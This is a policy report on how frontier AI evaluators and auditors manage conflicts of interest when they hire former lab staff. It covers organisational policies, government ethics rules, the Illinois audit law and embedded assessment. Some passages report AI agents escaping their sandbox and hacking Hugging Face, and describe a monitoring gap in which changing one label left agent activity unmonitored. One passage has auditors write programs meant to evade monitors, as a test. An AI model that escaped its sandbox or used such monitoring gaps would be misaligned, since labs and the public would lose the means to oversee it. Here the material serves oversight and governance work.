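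METR's ban on donations covers money given "by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". Read literally, it would allow a gift from somebody who left a lab last month and still holds millions of dollars of its stock. Former employees can gain as much from a lab's success as current ones, so a ban that also covered people who own stock in a lab would address the risk better.

Apollo has a stricter rule about personal finances than METR. It recuses anyone it considers to have a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it, while under METR's summary, a shareholder could stay on the team if METR disclosed the shareholding. But Apollo's recusal applies only to "that specific evaluation", so a former OpenAI employee who still owned OpenAI shares could lead an evaluation of Anthropic, even though a harsh finding about a competitor might make those shares more valuable.

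The three organisations also have different policies on taking money from labs. METR accepts free use of labs' models but no cash. Apollo generally asks labs to pay a fair market price. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and does other work for free, and it discloses in its public reports which arrangement applied. Apollo and SecureBio refuse pay that depends on the result, though an evaluator on a fixed fee may still want the next contract. Apollo also turns down separate grants and investments from organisations it evaluates, which a lab could otherwise use to reward a mild report.

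SecureBio's practices build on AEF-1, a standard it developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. The standard covers access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis and openness about methods. SecureBio says that it lets no AI developer control its research, and that it discloses its funding and other potential conflicts relevant to an assessment. A staff member's recent job at the lab being assessed would seem relevant, but SecureBio itself decides whether it is.

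One of SecureBio's additional practices helps when evaluators leave to join a lab. SecureBio keeps some test tasks entirely private and compares each model's score on them with its score on the rest. A large gap could reveal that a lab had trained on leaked tasks. The check could still fail if the departing evaluator had also seen the private tasks.

No regulator checks whether these organisations keep their promises, whereas an accounting firm that breaks the SEC's independence rules can face penalties. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues that the field lacks even shared definitions of independence and conflict of interest, so the credibility of each evaluation depends on the firm's reputation. Fathom campaigns for new institutions to oversee AI assurance, so it has a reason to stress the gap. But METR, Apollo and SecureBio handle the same conflicts differently, which supports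 its claim that shared definitions are missing.

### Government evaluators

US federal employees who evaluate AI models, such as those at CAISI, must follow the government's general ethics rules. Under one of them, 5 CFR 2635.502, employees who worked for a company within the past year must stay out of any matter in which it is a party if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question their impartiality. The agency can make an exception if its need for the employee outweighs the likely damage to public confidence.

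This is in effect a one-year cooling-off period that covers only the former employer. A former OpenAI researcher could normally evaluate Anthropic's models on her first day. CAISI might also have good reason to grant exceptions, because few other people can do the work. Collin Burns, who came to the centre from Anthropic, would probably have needed one to work on that company's models. There are so few labs to evaluate that a director who has to leave one to a deputy misses a large part of the job.

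Another rule, 5 CFR 2635.503, applies if a company learns that someone might join the government and then decides to give them a parting payment of more than $10,000 outside its established pay and benefits. The recipient must stay out of matters involving the company for two years from the date of the payment, unless the head of the agency waives the rule.

Suppose a lab lets a departing researcher keep $300,000 of unvested stock because she is going to CAISI. If the lab made a special exception for her, the two-year rule applies. If it has a written policy of doing this for everyone who enters public service, the payment probably counts as an established benefit and the rule doesn't apply, even though she may feel just as grateful to the lab.

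A criminal law forbids federal employees to work on matters that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, including the value of their shares. An exemption lets them work on a matter if they own no more than $15,000 of the company's publicly traded stock. An evaluator could therefore own a little Anthropic stock and still test its models, which the accountants' code would not allow. OpenAI shares don't qualify while the company remains private.

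All these rules bind federal employees. If the government hires a private evaluator, the rules don't automatically cover the evaluator's staff, who might have only their employer's policy to follow.

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so its staff are civil servants. The Civil Service Management Code requires them to declare any shares or business interests they could advance through their position, and the department can tell them to sell these. They must also stay out of decisions that could affect the value of their investments. The code sets no fixed waiting period for people who arrive from industry, so the department must judge each case.

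The UK is stricter about people leaving government than about people joining it. Its Business Appointment Rules can delay a senior civil servant's move to a company by up to two years. Yet the institute's best-known moves, including Geoffrey Irving's and Jade Leung's, have been from labs into government. Case-by-case decisions make some sense for these hires, since the institute could let a former Google DeepMind engineer test a DeepMind model she had nothing to do with. But outsiders would find it hard to check such decisions unless the institute published them.

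### The Illinois audit law

Levi and colleagues report that the governor of Illinois signed the state's audit law on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but the audit duty starts a year later. Every frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must then hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including its requirement that developers follow their own safety frameworks.

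The engrossed text of the bill, which predates the governor's signature, contains two main tests of independence. A company may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it may not make payment depend on the audit's results. Neither test concerns where the auditor's staff used to work. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, which covers the final law, confirms that the auditor must have "demonstrated competence".

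The engrossed text doesn't define "financial interest", and the ban applies to the "third party" that the company hires. If an audit firm owns no stock in a lab but its lead auditor owns $2 million of the lab's stock, the lab could argue that the firm itself has no interest. A court might reject this argument because accepting it would defeat the purpose of the ban, so an audit firm would be unwise to rely on it.

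The disclosure rules are more demanding. The auditor's report must list everyone who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they have, and how the auditor manages those conflicts. The lead auditor must sign it. Readers should then be able to connect a conflict with a person, which they can't do from METR's general statement about social ties. The company may redact the published report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with other laws, but an auditor's job history doesn't obviously fall under any of these. However, a past job will appear in the report only if somebody decides it is a conflict.

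The Illinois text may also increase demand for former lab staff. It defines competence partly as experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Many of those people have worked at labs, and an audit firm new to the field may have to recruit some of them to qualify.

The Illinois law requires audits to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which could bring in stricter rules. In US accounting, generally accepted auditing standards are a specific set of rules that require independence, and accountants may not audit a period in which they worked for the client. If a court read the Illinois law that way, the researcher in the example could not take part in an audit that covered her time at the lab. But AI auditors have no generally accepted standards of their own, so a court might well read the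 phrase more loosely.

Under the engrossed text, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, and a far smaller share for the largest labs. The penalties apply to the developer, not to an auditor who hides a conflict.

State officials may also struggle to check an audit. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, although the company must keep a copy. A 2025 Illinois bill would have given the attorney general access to it, according to *AI Audits*, a memo from that year comparing state and EU rules. The memo also reports that legislators in California and New York removed audit requirements from their own bills. Illinois therefore went further than either state, but with a weaker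 check on the auditor than its 2025 bill proposed.

### Europe, New York City and Congress

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but its signatories by September 2025 included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (*AI Audits*). Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). The appendix sets no waiting period before a company's former employees can evaluate its models.

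Companies can do without an external evaluator in some cases, including when they have searched for a qualified one and failed to find one. A stricter definition of independence could lead to fewer external evaluations. If the EU excluded everyone who had ever worked at a frontier lab, a company that didn't want an outside evaluation would find it easier to claim that nobody suitable was available. *AI Audits* notes that the company would still have to explain in its report to the regulator why it had no external evaluator.

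New York City's rule covers a much simpler product, software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor has to test it for bias by race and sex within the year before an employer uses it. The city's definition of independence excludes three groups:

- anyone who is or was involved in using, developing or distributing the software;
- anyone with a job at the employer or the software's vendor during the audit;
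- anyone with a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either company during the audit.

The first exclusion is permanent and depends on what a person worked on, not on who employed them. A programmer who built the software can never audit it, but a colleague who worked on a different product could audit it the day after leaving. This exclusion addresses the self-review threat better than a one-year wait does.

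The rule would be harder to apply to a frontier lab. Thousands of people may contribute to one model, and later models reuse some of their work. A strict version could exclude almost every former engineer from auditing the lab for years, while an economist such as METR's Tom Cunningham might be eligible immediately. Applying the rule to individual components, such as a particular test or monitor, would keep more people eligible. The rule also doesn't cover friendships, so an eligible auditor might still have to judge the work of a close colleague.

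Congress has not passed a comparable rule, though DLA Piper says independent audits are under consideration in a bipartisan discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act". The engrossed Illinois text would let developers follow a federal law instead if the state has approved it as a substitute. The federal law's audit requirements would have to be at least as strict as the state's, but it wouldn't need a rule on past employment, because Illinois has none.

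### What rules about individuals miss

An audit team with no personal ties to a lab still needs the lab's permission for access, and may need its permission to publish. Anthropic had a general right to veto METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March. METR wrote then that it wanted the company to have only a right to redact. The terms have since changed, but not consistently in that direction.

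| METR publication in 2026 | Could a company block it? | Could a company redact it? |
|---|---|---|
| March, sabotage risk at Anthropic | Yes | Yes, and METR reworded one minor point |
| May, automated research at Anthropic | Yes | Yes, but Anthropic removed nothing |
| May, AI agents at four companies | No, but each could withdraw beforehand | Yes, for non-public information |
| 20 October, misalignment at Anthropic | Yes | Yes, but Anthropic removed nothing |
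| 5 November, two reports on AI research at Anthropic | No | Yes, for non-public information |

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR staff were getting access close to an employee's. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six people received this access, and Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish. Jurkovic and colleagues still worked under a veto five days later because their review had begun before the announcement. By November, the only restriction METR described was Anthropic's right to redact non-public information. METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had used that right and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information.

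Redaction can still remove a lot from a report, as it did with one of the November reports. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can at least see that something is missing. They couldn't have seen that if Anthropic had vetoed a whole review and kept METR from mentioning it.

An unused veto can also affect a report, because the evaluator may soften the text in advance. The same can happen without a veto. None of the four companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had a right to approve it, but METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced some of its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither "solidly defensible" nor particularly relevant, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and challenged relatively few redactions. METR stands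 by its conclusions.

The companies in that report could also withdraw any time before they approved the use of their non-public information, and METR would not tell anyone. Readers know that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed to the end, but not whether another company started and withdrew. If companies with bad results tend to withdraw, the published findings will make the industry look safer than it is.

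Control over access may matter more than control over the text. Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic also provides the hardware and office space that the six METR staff use. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site investigating an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, but couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Replacing a former insider on that team with an outsider would not have given the team that access.

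Charnock and colleagues recommend settling access, independence and legal protections before an assessment starts. The lab would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and evaluators would take serious unresolved problems to its board or, if that failed, eventually to a government body. They also mention cooling-off periods to keep evaluators from taking one lab's trade secrets straight to a competitor. These would restrict where evaluators work next, but wouldn't restrict hiring former lab staff as evaluators.

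A firm can also have a conflict of interest, even if none of its evaluators owns shares in the AI company. Anthropic has named the consultancy Accenture as one of its evaluators. Accenture also has a partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude, which gives it a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the company. But losing Anthropic would probably hurt Accenture very little, because it has roughly $70 billion in annual revenue from many clients.

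*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats disclosure and recusal as workable for financial conflicts of interest, but finds political and ideological conflicts harder to identify and contain. It also recommends that companies pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. Illinois lets the company choose, so an auditor that wants to be rehired in 2029 will have a reason to please the company in 2028, wherever its staff used to work.

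## How can an audit use former insiders and limit their influence?

Most current rules concern whether a former insider may work on an audit, but an evaluator also has to decide what role to give that person. A former insider could run the whole audit, design a single test, or spend an afternoon answering the team's questions. A smaller role limits how much the person's ties can affect the result, but also how much the audit gains from their knowledge.

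### The proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage and colleagues accept that AI audits may need exceptions to the usual independence rules from finance because so few people have the right skills, but they say auditors must justify any exception and disclose it prominently. A person's leeway depends on how much control they have over the audit.

The main text bars every individual auditor from holding direct equity in the company, but a footnote limits the ban to lead auditors and requires others only to disclose what they own. The footnote's reasoning is that many experts on frontier AI own lab shares, and excluding them all could leave too few auditors. Under this exception, a non-lead auditor with $2 million of a lab's stock could design the test used to decide whether its new model is safe to release, as long as they disclosed the holding. Disclosure is weak protection, given how badly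 people in the jar-of-coins experiment adjusted for disclosed incentives. The stricter rule in the main text seems better for anyone who can sell their shares.

Where a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, recent lab employees could work as subcontractors with "a very specific technical remit", under a lead auditor who has fewer ties. This works better for tasks whose results others can check. For example, a recent leaver could write programs that try to evade the lab's monitoring software, and anyone on the team could rerun them to see whether the monitors catch them. Somebody else should also write such programs, because a leaver who wanted to protect the lab could write weak ones. Loyalty has much more room to affect the answer if the lead asks the leaver whether the monitoring is adequate, since that is a matter of judgment.

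A narrow task also leaves much of the subcontractor's knowledge unused. Someone who spends the whole audit attacking one monitor may never mention that the lab keeps a second set of logs, or that its last safety report left out an incident. The lead auditor could learn some of this by interviewing the subcontractor before settling the audit's scope, within the limits of any confidentiality agreement. A written record of the interview would let a later reviewer see which suggestions the lead auditor followed up.

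The last part of the proposal is a public register of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. Readers could then check whether an auditor used to work at the lab, instead of relying on the audit firm to decide whether an old job counts as a conflict. Publishing shareholdings in broad bands would give auditors some privacy. A register would work much less well for friendships, which are hard to define and which few people would want to list.

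Many of the paper's authors have a stake in these rules. Brundage is a former insider, and the co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, both of which would want to carry out such audits. They would benefit from rules that let former insiders keep working, though they also know better than most how hard it is to find auditors. *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) discusses how AVERI tries to stay close to the industry while remaining independent of it.

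### Could the lead auditor be a front?

An audit firm could get around the proposal by appointing a lead auditor with no ties to the lab and letting the subcontractor run everything. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but argue that a lead auditor could be a front under any conflict rules, so the possibility is not a decisive objection to having such rules. They also suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, and cite research on financial audits in which a signature requirement improved results.

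The reply is only partly convincing. The rule gives a firm that is short of experts a reason to use a front, because the firm can't openly appoint the best-qualified person to lead the audit if that person has just left the lab. A lead could also become a front without anyone intending to cheat. One who trained as an accountant, for example, may be unable to tell whether the subcontractor's 20 attempts at a dangerous task were enough, and so accept whatever the subcontractor recommends.

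Signing an audit should make the lead auditor more careful, because the lead's reputation depends on the findings, but it can't make the lead more competent. The partner who signs a company's accounts is an accountant and can redo the calculations, whereas a lead who doesn't understand an AI test can't check it, however careful he or she is. So the evidence from financial audits may not fully apply to AI audits whose leads lack technical training.

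A better check would be to ask the lead to explain the main conclusions without the subcontractor in the room. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to record their evidence, criteria and reasons for key judgments in enough detail for another auditor to verify the results. Those records could show whether the lead ever overruled the subcontractor. If the lead accepted all 40 of the subcontractor's recommendations, an overseer would have reason to look more closely, even though all 40 may have been good.

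### Other ways to divide the work

Audit teams could also use several simpler designs, alone or together. Nobody appears to have tested them against each other in AI audits, so the comparison below is a judgment about which problem each would address.

| Design | What it removes or weakens | What the audit loses |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal from audits of a former employer | Friendships at the audited lab and self-review | The recruit's specific knowledge of that lab |
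| Mixed team | Shared blind spots | Little knowledge, but some time spent on disagreements |
| Second reviewer with no lab background | Lenient judgments that appear in the audit's records | Little knowledge, but the reviewer's time |
| Former insiders write the questions and others grade the answers | Influence over the verdict | Some ability to interpret the answers |
| Forced sale of equity | The financial stake | People who can't or won't sell |

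Recusal is the easiest option to explain to the public. It still lets a former OpenAI researcher use general skills in audits of Anthropic or Google, and it fits the evidence from European banks that a past job at the audited company matters more than one elsewhere in the industry. But it can leave a team made up mostly of a competitor's former staff. If an evaluator has ten technical staff, four from OpenAI, four from Anthropic and two from neither, only six could audit OpenAI, and four of those six would have worked for Anthropic, its main competitor.

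An audit can keep its former insiders and add outsiders to the team. As the correlated-error model suggests, an outsider with different blind spots can add more than a second insider with better skills. This benefit disappears if the outsiders defer to the person who used to build the systems, which would be natural. Asking everyone to write down their views before the team discusses them would help, because it would record the outsiders' doubts before the former insider could explain them away.

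A second reviewer can catch a finding worded more mildly than the evidence supports, but is much less likely to catch a problem that a former insider noticed and never wrote down. In the invented example from the start of the report, the former insider keeps quiet about 24 of the lab's 100 problems. If a reviewer rechecked a random quarter of the work and, like the outsider, found half the problems in it, they would find about three of those 24 (24 × 0.25 × 0.5). It would make more sense to recheck the parts where a harsh finding would hurt the lab most.

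Having the insider write the questions and outsiders grade the answers looks more promising, at least in theory. In the same example, outsiders report 95% of the problems they find. If the insider's questions enabled them to find 80% of the lab's problems instead of 50%, they would expose 76%, nearly the 77% that the insider and an outsider would expose by each doing the whole audit separately. Even if the questions gave the outsiders only 30% of the insider's advantage, they would find 59% of problems and expose 56%, as many as the insider working alone.

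A former insider can protect the lab by leaving out an awkward question, so outsiders should be free to add their own. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, in which auditors fix their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. Somebody would then notice if the auditors dropped a question partway through or changed the pass mark after the lab had missed it.

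Graders may also misread the lab's answers. If the lab says it monitors "all production agents", a former employee may know that this excludes the agents its researchers use. The graders could ask the former employee in writing what a term means, without asking whether the answer is good enough.

Requiring auditors to sell their shares in the lab loses none of their knowledge if they agree to do it. But the people who left most recently are likely to have the most current knowledge and the most stock they can't yet sell, so a strict rule would exclude some of them until they can. Selling shares also doesn't address friendships with former colleagues, so this rule works best alongside one of the others.

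### Embedded assessment

An evaluator can also get inside knowledge through embedded assessment, without hiring anyone from the lab. Embedded evaluators don't receive shares for being there, and they see how the lab works now rather than how it worked when a former employee was there.

Access during development matters because some problems arise long before a model's release. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model couldn't have caught this, because the behaviour arose much earlier.

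One flaw that METR's researcher found in Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026 shows what a visitor can learn. The monitors covered only activity that the company's software labelled as coming from Claude Code, its coding tool. Changing one setting changed the label, and the agent's activity was then not monitored at all. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A former employee would probably have known about it only if they had recently worked on that system. Anthropic fixed another gap in its monitoring less than 24 hours after METR found it.

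METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack during six days at OpenAI. They had planned to spend two days, but after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Being on site seems to have made it easier to notice what was missing and ask for it.

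In September both companies' chief executives promised evaluators more access. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of evaluators ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk assessors. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the promises but warns that they may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the labs ignore the evaluators' findings when making decisions.

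After six METR evaluators moved into Anthropic's offices, Hugging Face policy chief Irene Solaiman cautioned that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says it is in early discussions with Hugging Face, which may become an evaluator itself.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In November the company announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The access appears much more restricted than Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, gets six weeks with a handful of models and some of OpenAI's internal tests. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether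 to grant it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this is not comparable to employee-level access.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots but argues that they don't meet Altman's pledge. He reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. In this case, some former insiders were more critical of their old employer than the evaluators who had agreed to its terms.

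Embedded evaluators can also learn things they aren't free to publish, much like former employees under a confidentiality agreement. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Unlike most former employees, however, Apollo can announce that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the deal.

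### Familiarity and waiting periods inside the lab

Evaluators who work inside a lab can form the ties that their employer hoped to avoid by not hiring insiders. An evaluator who has spent two years in Anthropic's office probably has more friends there than an engineer who left two years ago, yet a rule about former employees would apply only to the engineer. Charnock and colleagues recognise that long proximity threatens independence. They suggest that evaluators who aren't embedded should periodically review the findings, and that evaluators could rotate between assessments.

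Rotating auditors means that newcomers have to learn the lab's systems, but staggering the rotation would limit how many are learning at once. If a team of six replaced one person every two months, each would stay for a year. If learning the systems took two months, five of the six would always know them. But the evaluator would need six new people a year for a single lab, which may be more than it can find.

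Evaluators can feel pressure even without friendships at the company they are evaluating. METR acknowledged that such pressure had affected how it wrote up both its report on four companies and its OpenAI investigation. In the OpenAI case, it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outside researchers to investigate serious incidents. Rotating staff wouldn't remove that pressure, because METR as an organisation would still want future invitations.

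The labs want waiting periods too, to protect their secrets from competitors. Charnock and colleagues point out that with strong enough restrictions, embedded evaluators might pose less risk than the lab's own employees, who may be free to join a rival immediately. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots include cooling-off periods.

A waiting period before an evaluator's next job can protect secrets without necessarily protecting independence. If it only stopped evaluators from joining a competitor, someone who had assessed OpenAI would have to wait before working at Google but could accept a job at OpenAI the next day. The public has more reason to worry about the job at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues would let the waiting period cover both kinds of job, and they cite a US rule that, for one year, bars certain senior bank examiners from taking paid work at a bank they have supervised.

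Waiting periods for individual auditors also wouldn't stop a lab from buying the firm that evaluates it. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, for more than $5 billion, according to a report by *The Information* that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire reportedly declined. The hope of a sale that large could influence a firm's owners far more than the hope of a lab salary influences one auditor.

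Labs may also influence who does the assessment. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who work on site, and it can screen them for conflicts of interest as well as security. A lab could use this power to keep out a former employee with a grievance, or anyone who knew where to look for problems. There is no sign that OpenAI has done this. Still, it would be better for the evaluator to judge conflicts of interest and for the lab to check only security.

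### The case against excluding all former insiders

Charnock and colleagues think excluding everyone with previous connections to a frontier lab would probably be impractical and undesirable, because so few people have the expertise. They would rather have conflicts disclosed and managed in proportion to the risk. They don't estimate how many qualified people a ban would remove, so the strength of their argument is hard to judge.

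The case for using former insiders is stronger for some audit work than for the rest. Charnock and colleagues say that judging whether a lab's alignment methods will still work on more capable models may take skills comparable to those of a senior alignment researcher. Many people with those skills have probably worked at a lab. Checking whether the monitors cover every team takes much less specialised knowledge, and an embedded outsider could do it.

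Embedded access therefore weakens the case for hiring a lab's own former staff. It gives an evaluator current knowledge of the lab's systems, which is the part of a former employee's knowledge that goes out of date fastest. It doesn't provide years of experience training models, but the evaluator can get that by hiring people who left a different lab.

### Staffing a five-person audit

The designs are easier to compare using an example. Suppose five people are auditing how well a lab monitors its AI agents, and two of them used to work there. Ana left six months ago after helping to build the monitoring software, and still owns $2 million of the lab's stock. Ben left three years ago, worked on training models, and has no shares. The other three are an experienced auditor from an accounting firm, a security tester and a university researcher in machine learning, none of whom has ever worked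 at a lab.

| Design | Ana | Ben | The other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal | Subcontractor on one technical task, with her shares disclosed | Could lead, with his old job on the register | Do the rest, and one leads if Ben doesn't |
| Recusal from a former employer | Off the audit | Off the audit | Do the whole audit |
| Mixed team | Full member | Full member | Full members, and one leads |
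| Second reviewer | Full member | Full member | Two join the audit and the researcher reviews it |
| Split questions and grading | Writes questions | Writes questions | Grade the answers and write the report |
| Forced sale | Joins after selling her shares | Full member | Full members |
| Embedded assessment | Off the audit | Reviews the findings from outside | Work inside the lab |

The *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal addresses Ana's shares and her recent departure, but nothing in it would stop the lead from asking her to test monitors she helped build. The lead would have to notice this self-review problem and assign her other work, such as testing the environments meant to keep agents off the internet. That would be safer but would use less of her expertise.

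Ben seems suited to lead the audit because he has the technical skill, no financial stake and no part in the monitoring software. But three years may not be long enough to satisfy readers of the audit, if they think as investors in European banks seemed to. If the auditor from the accounting firm leads instead and relies on Ben for every technical judgment, Ben could end up running the audit in the auditor's name.

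Recusal keeps Ana from judging her own work and from judging a company whose stock she owns, but it leaves three people to do the work of five, and they would have to find out for themselves which logs to ask for. The mixed team and the second reviewer keep all the knowledge, but they let Ana help judge her own work while she owns the stock. Forcing her to sell would remove only the financial conflict, and if her shares are still under lock-up, she may not be able to join in time.

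A combination would probably work best. Ana could spend a day listing the records the team should request, as far as her confidentiality agreement allows, and then leave the audit. Ben could help design tests and explain technical terms, but not grade the results. The auditor from the accounting firm would lead the audit and sign the report. The university researcher would check the technical judgments so that the lead auditor didn't depend on Ben, and the security tester would rerun the most important tests.

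If the lab allowed embedded access, the researcher and the security tester could work inside it and would soon rely much less on Ana's list. The plan would also depend on each person's circumstances. Ana could do more if she had sold her shares and had worked on something other than monitoring. Ben should do less if he still shares a house with the head of the monitoring team, however long ago he left the lab.
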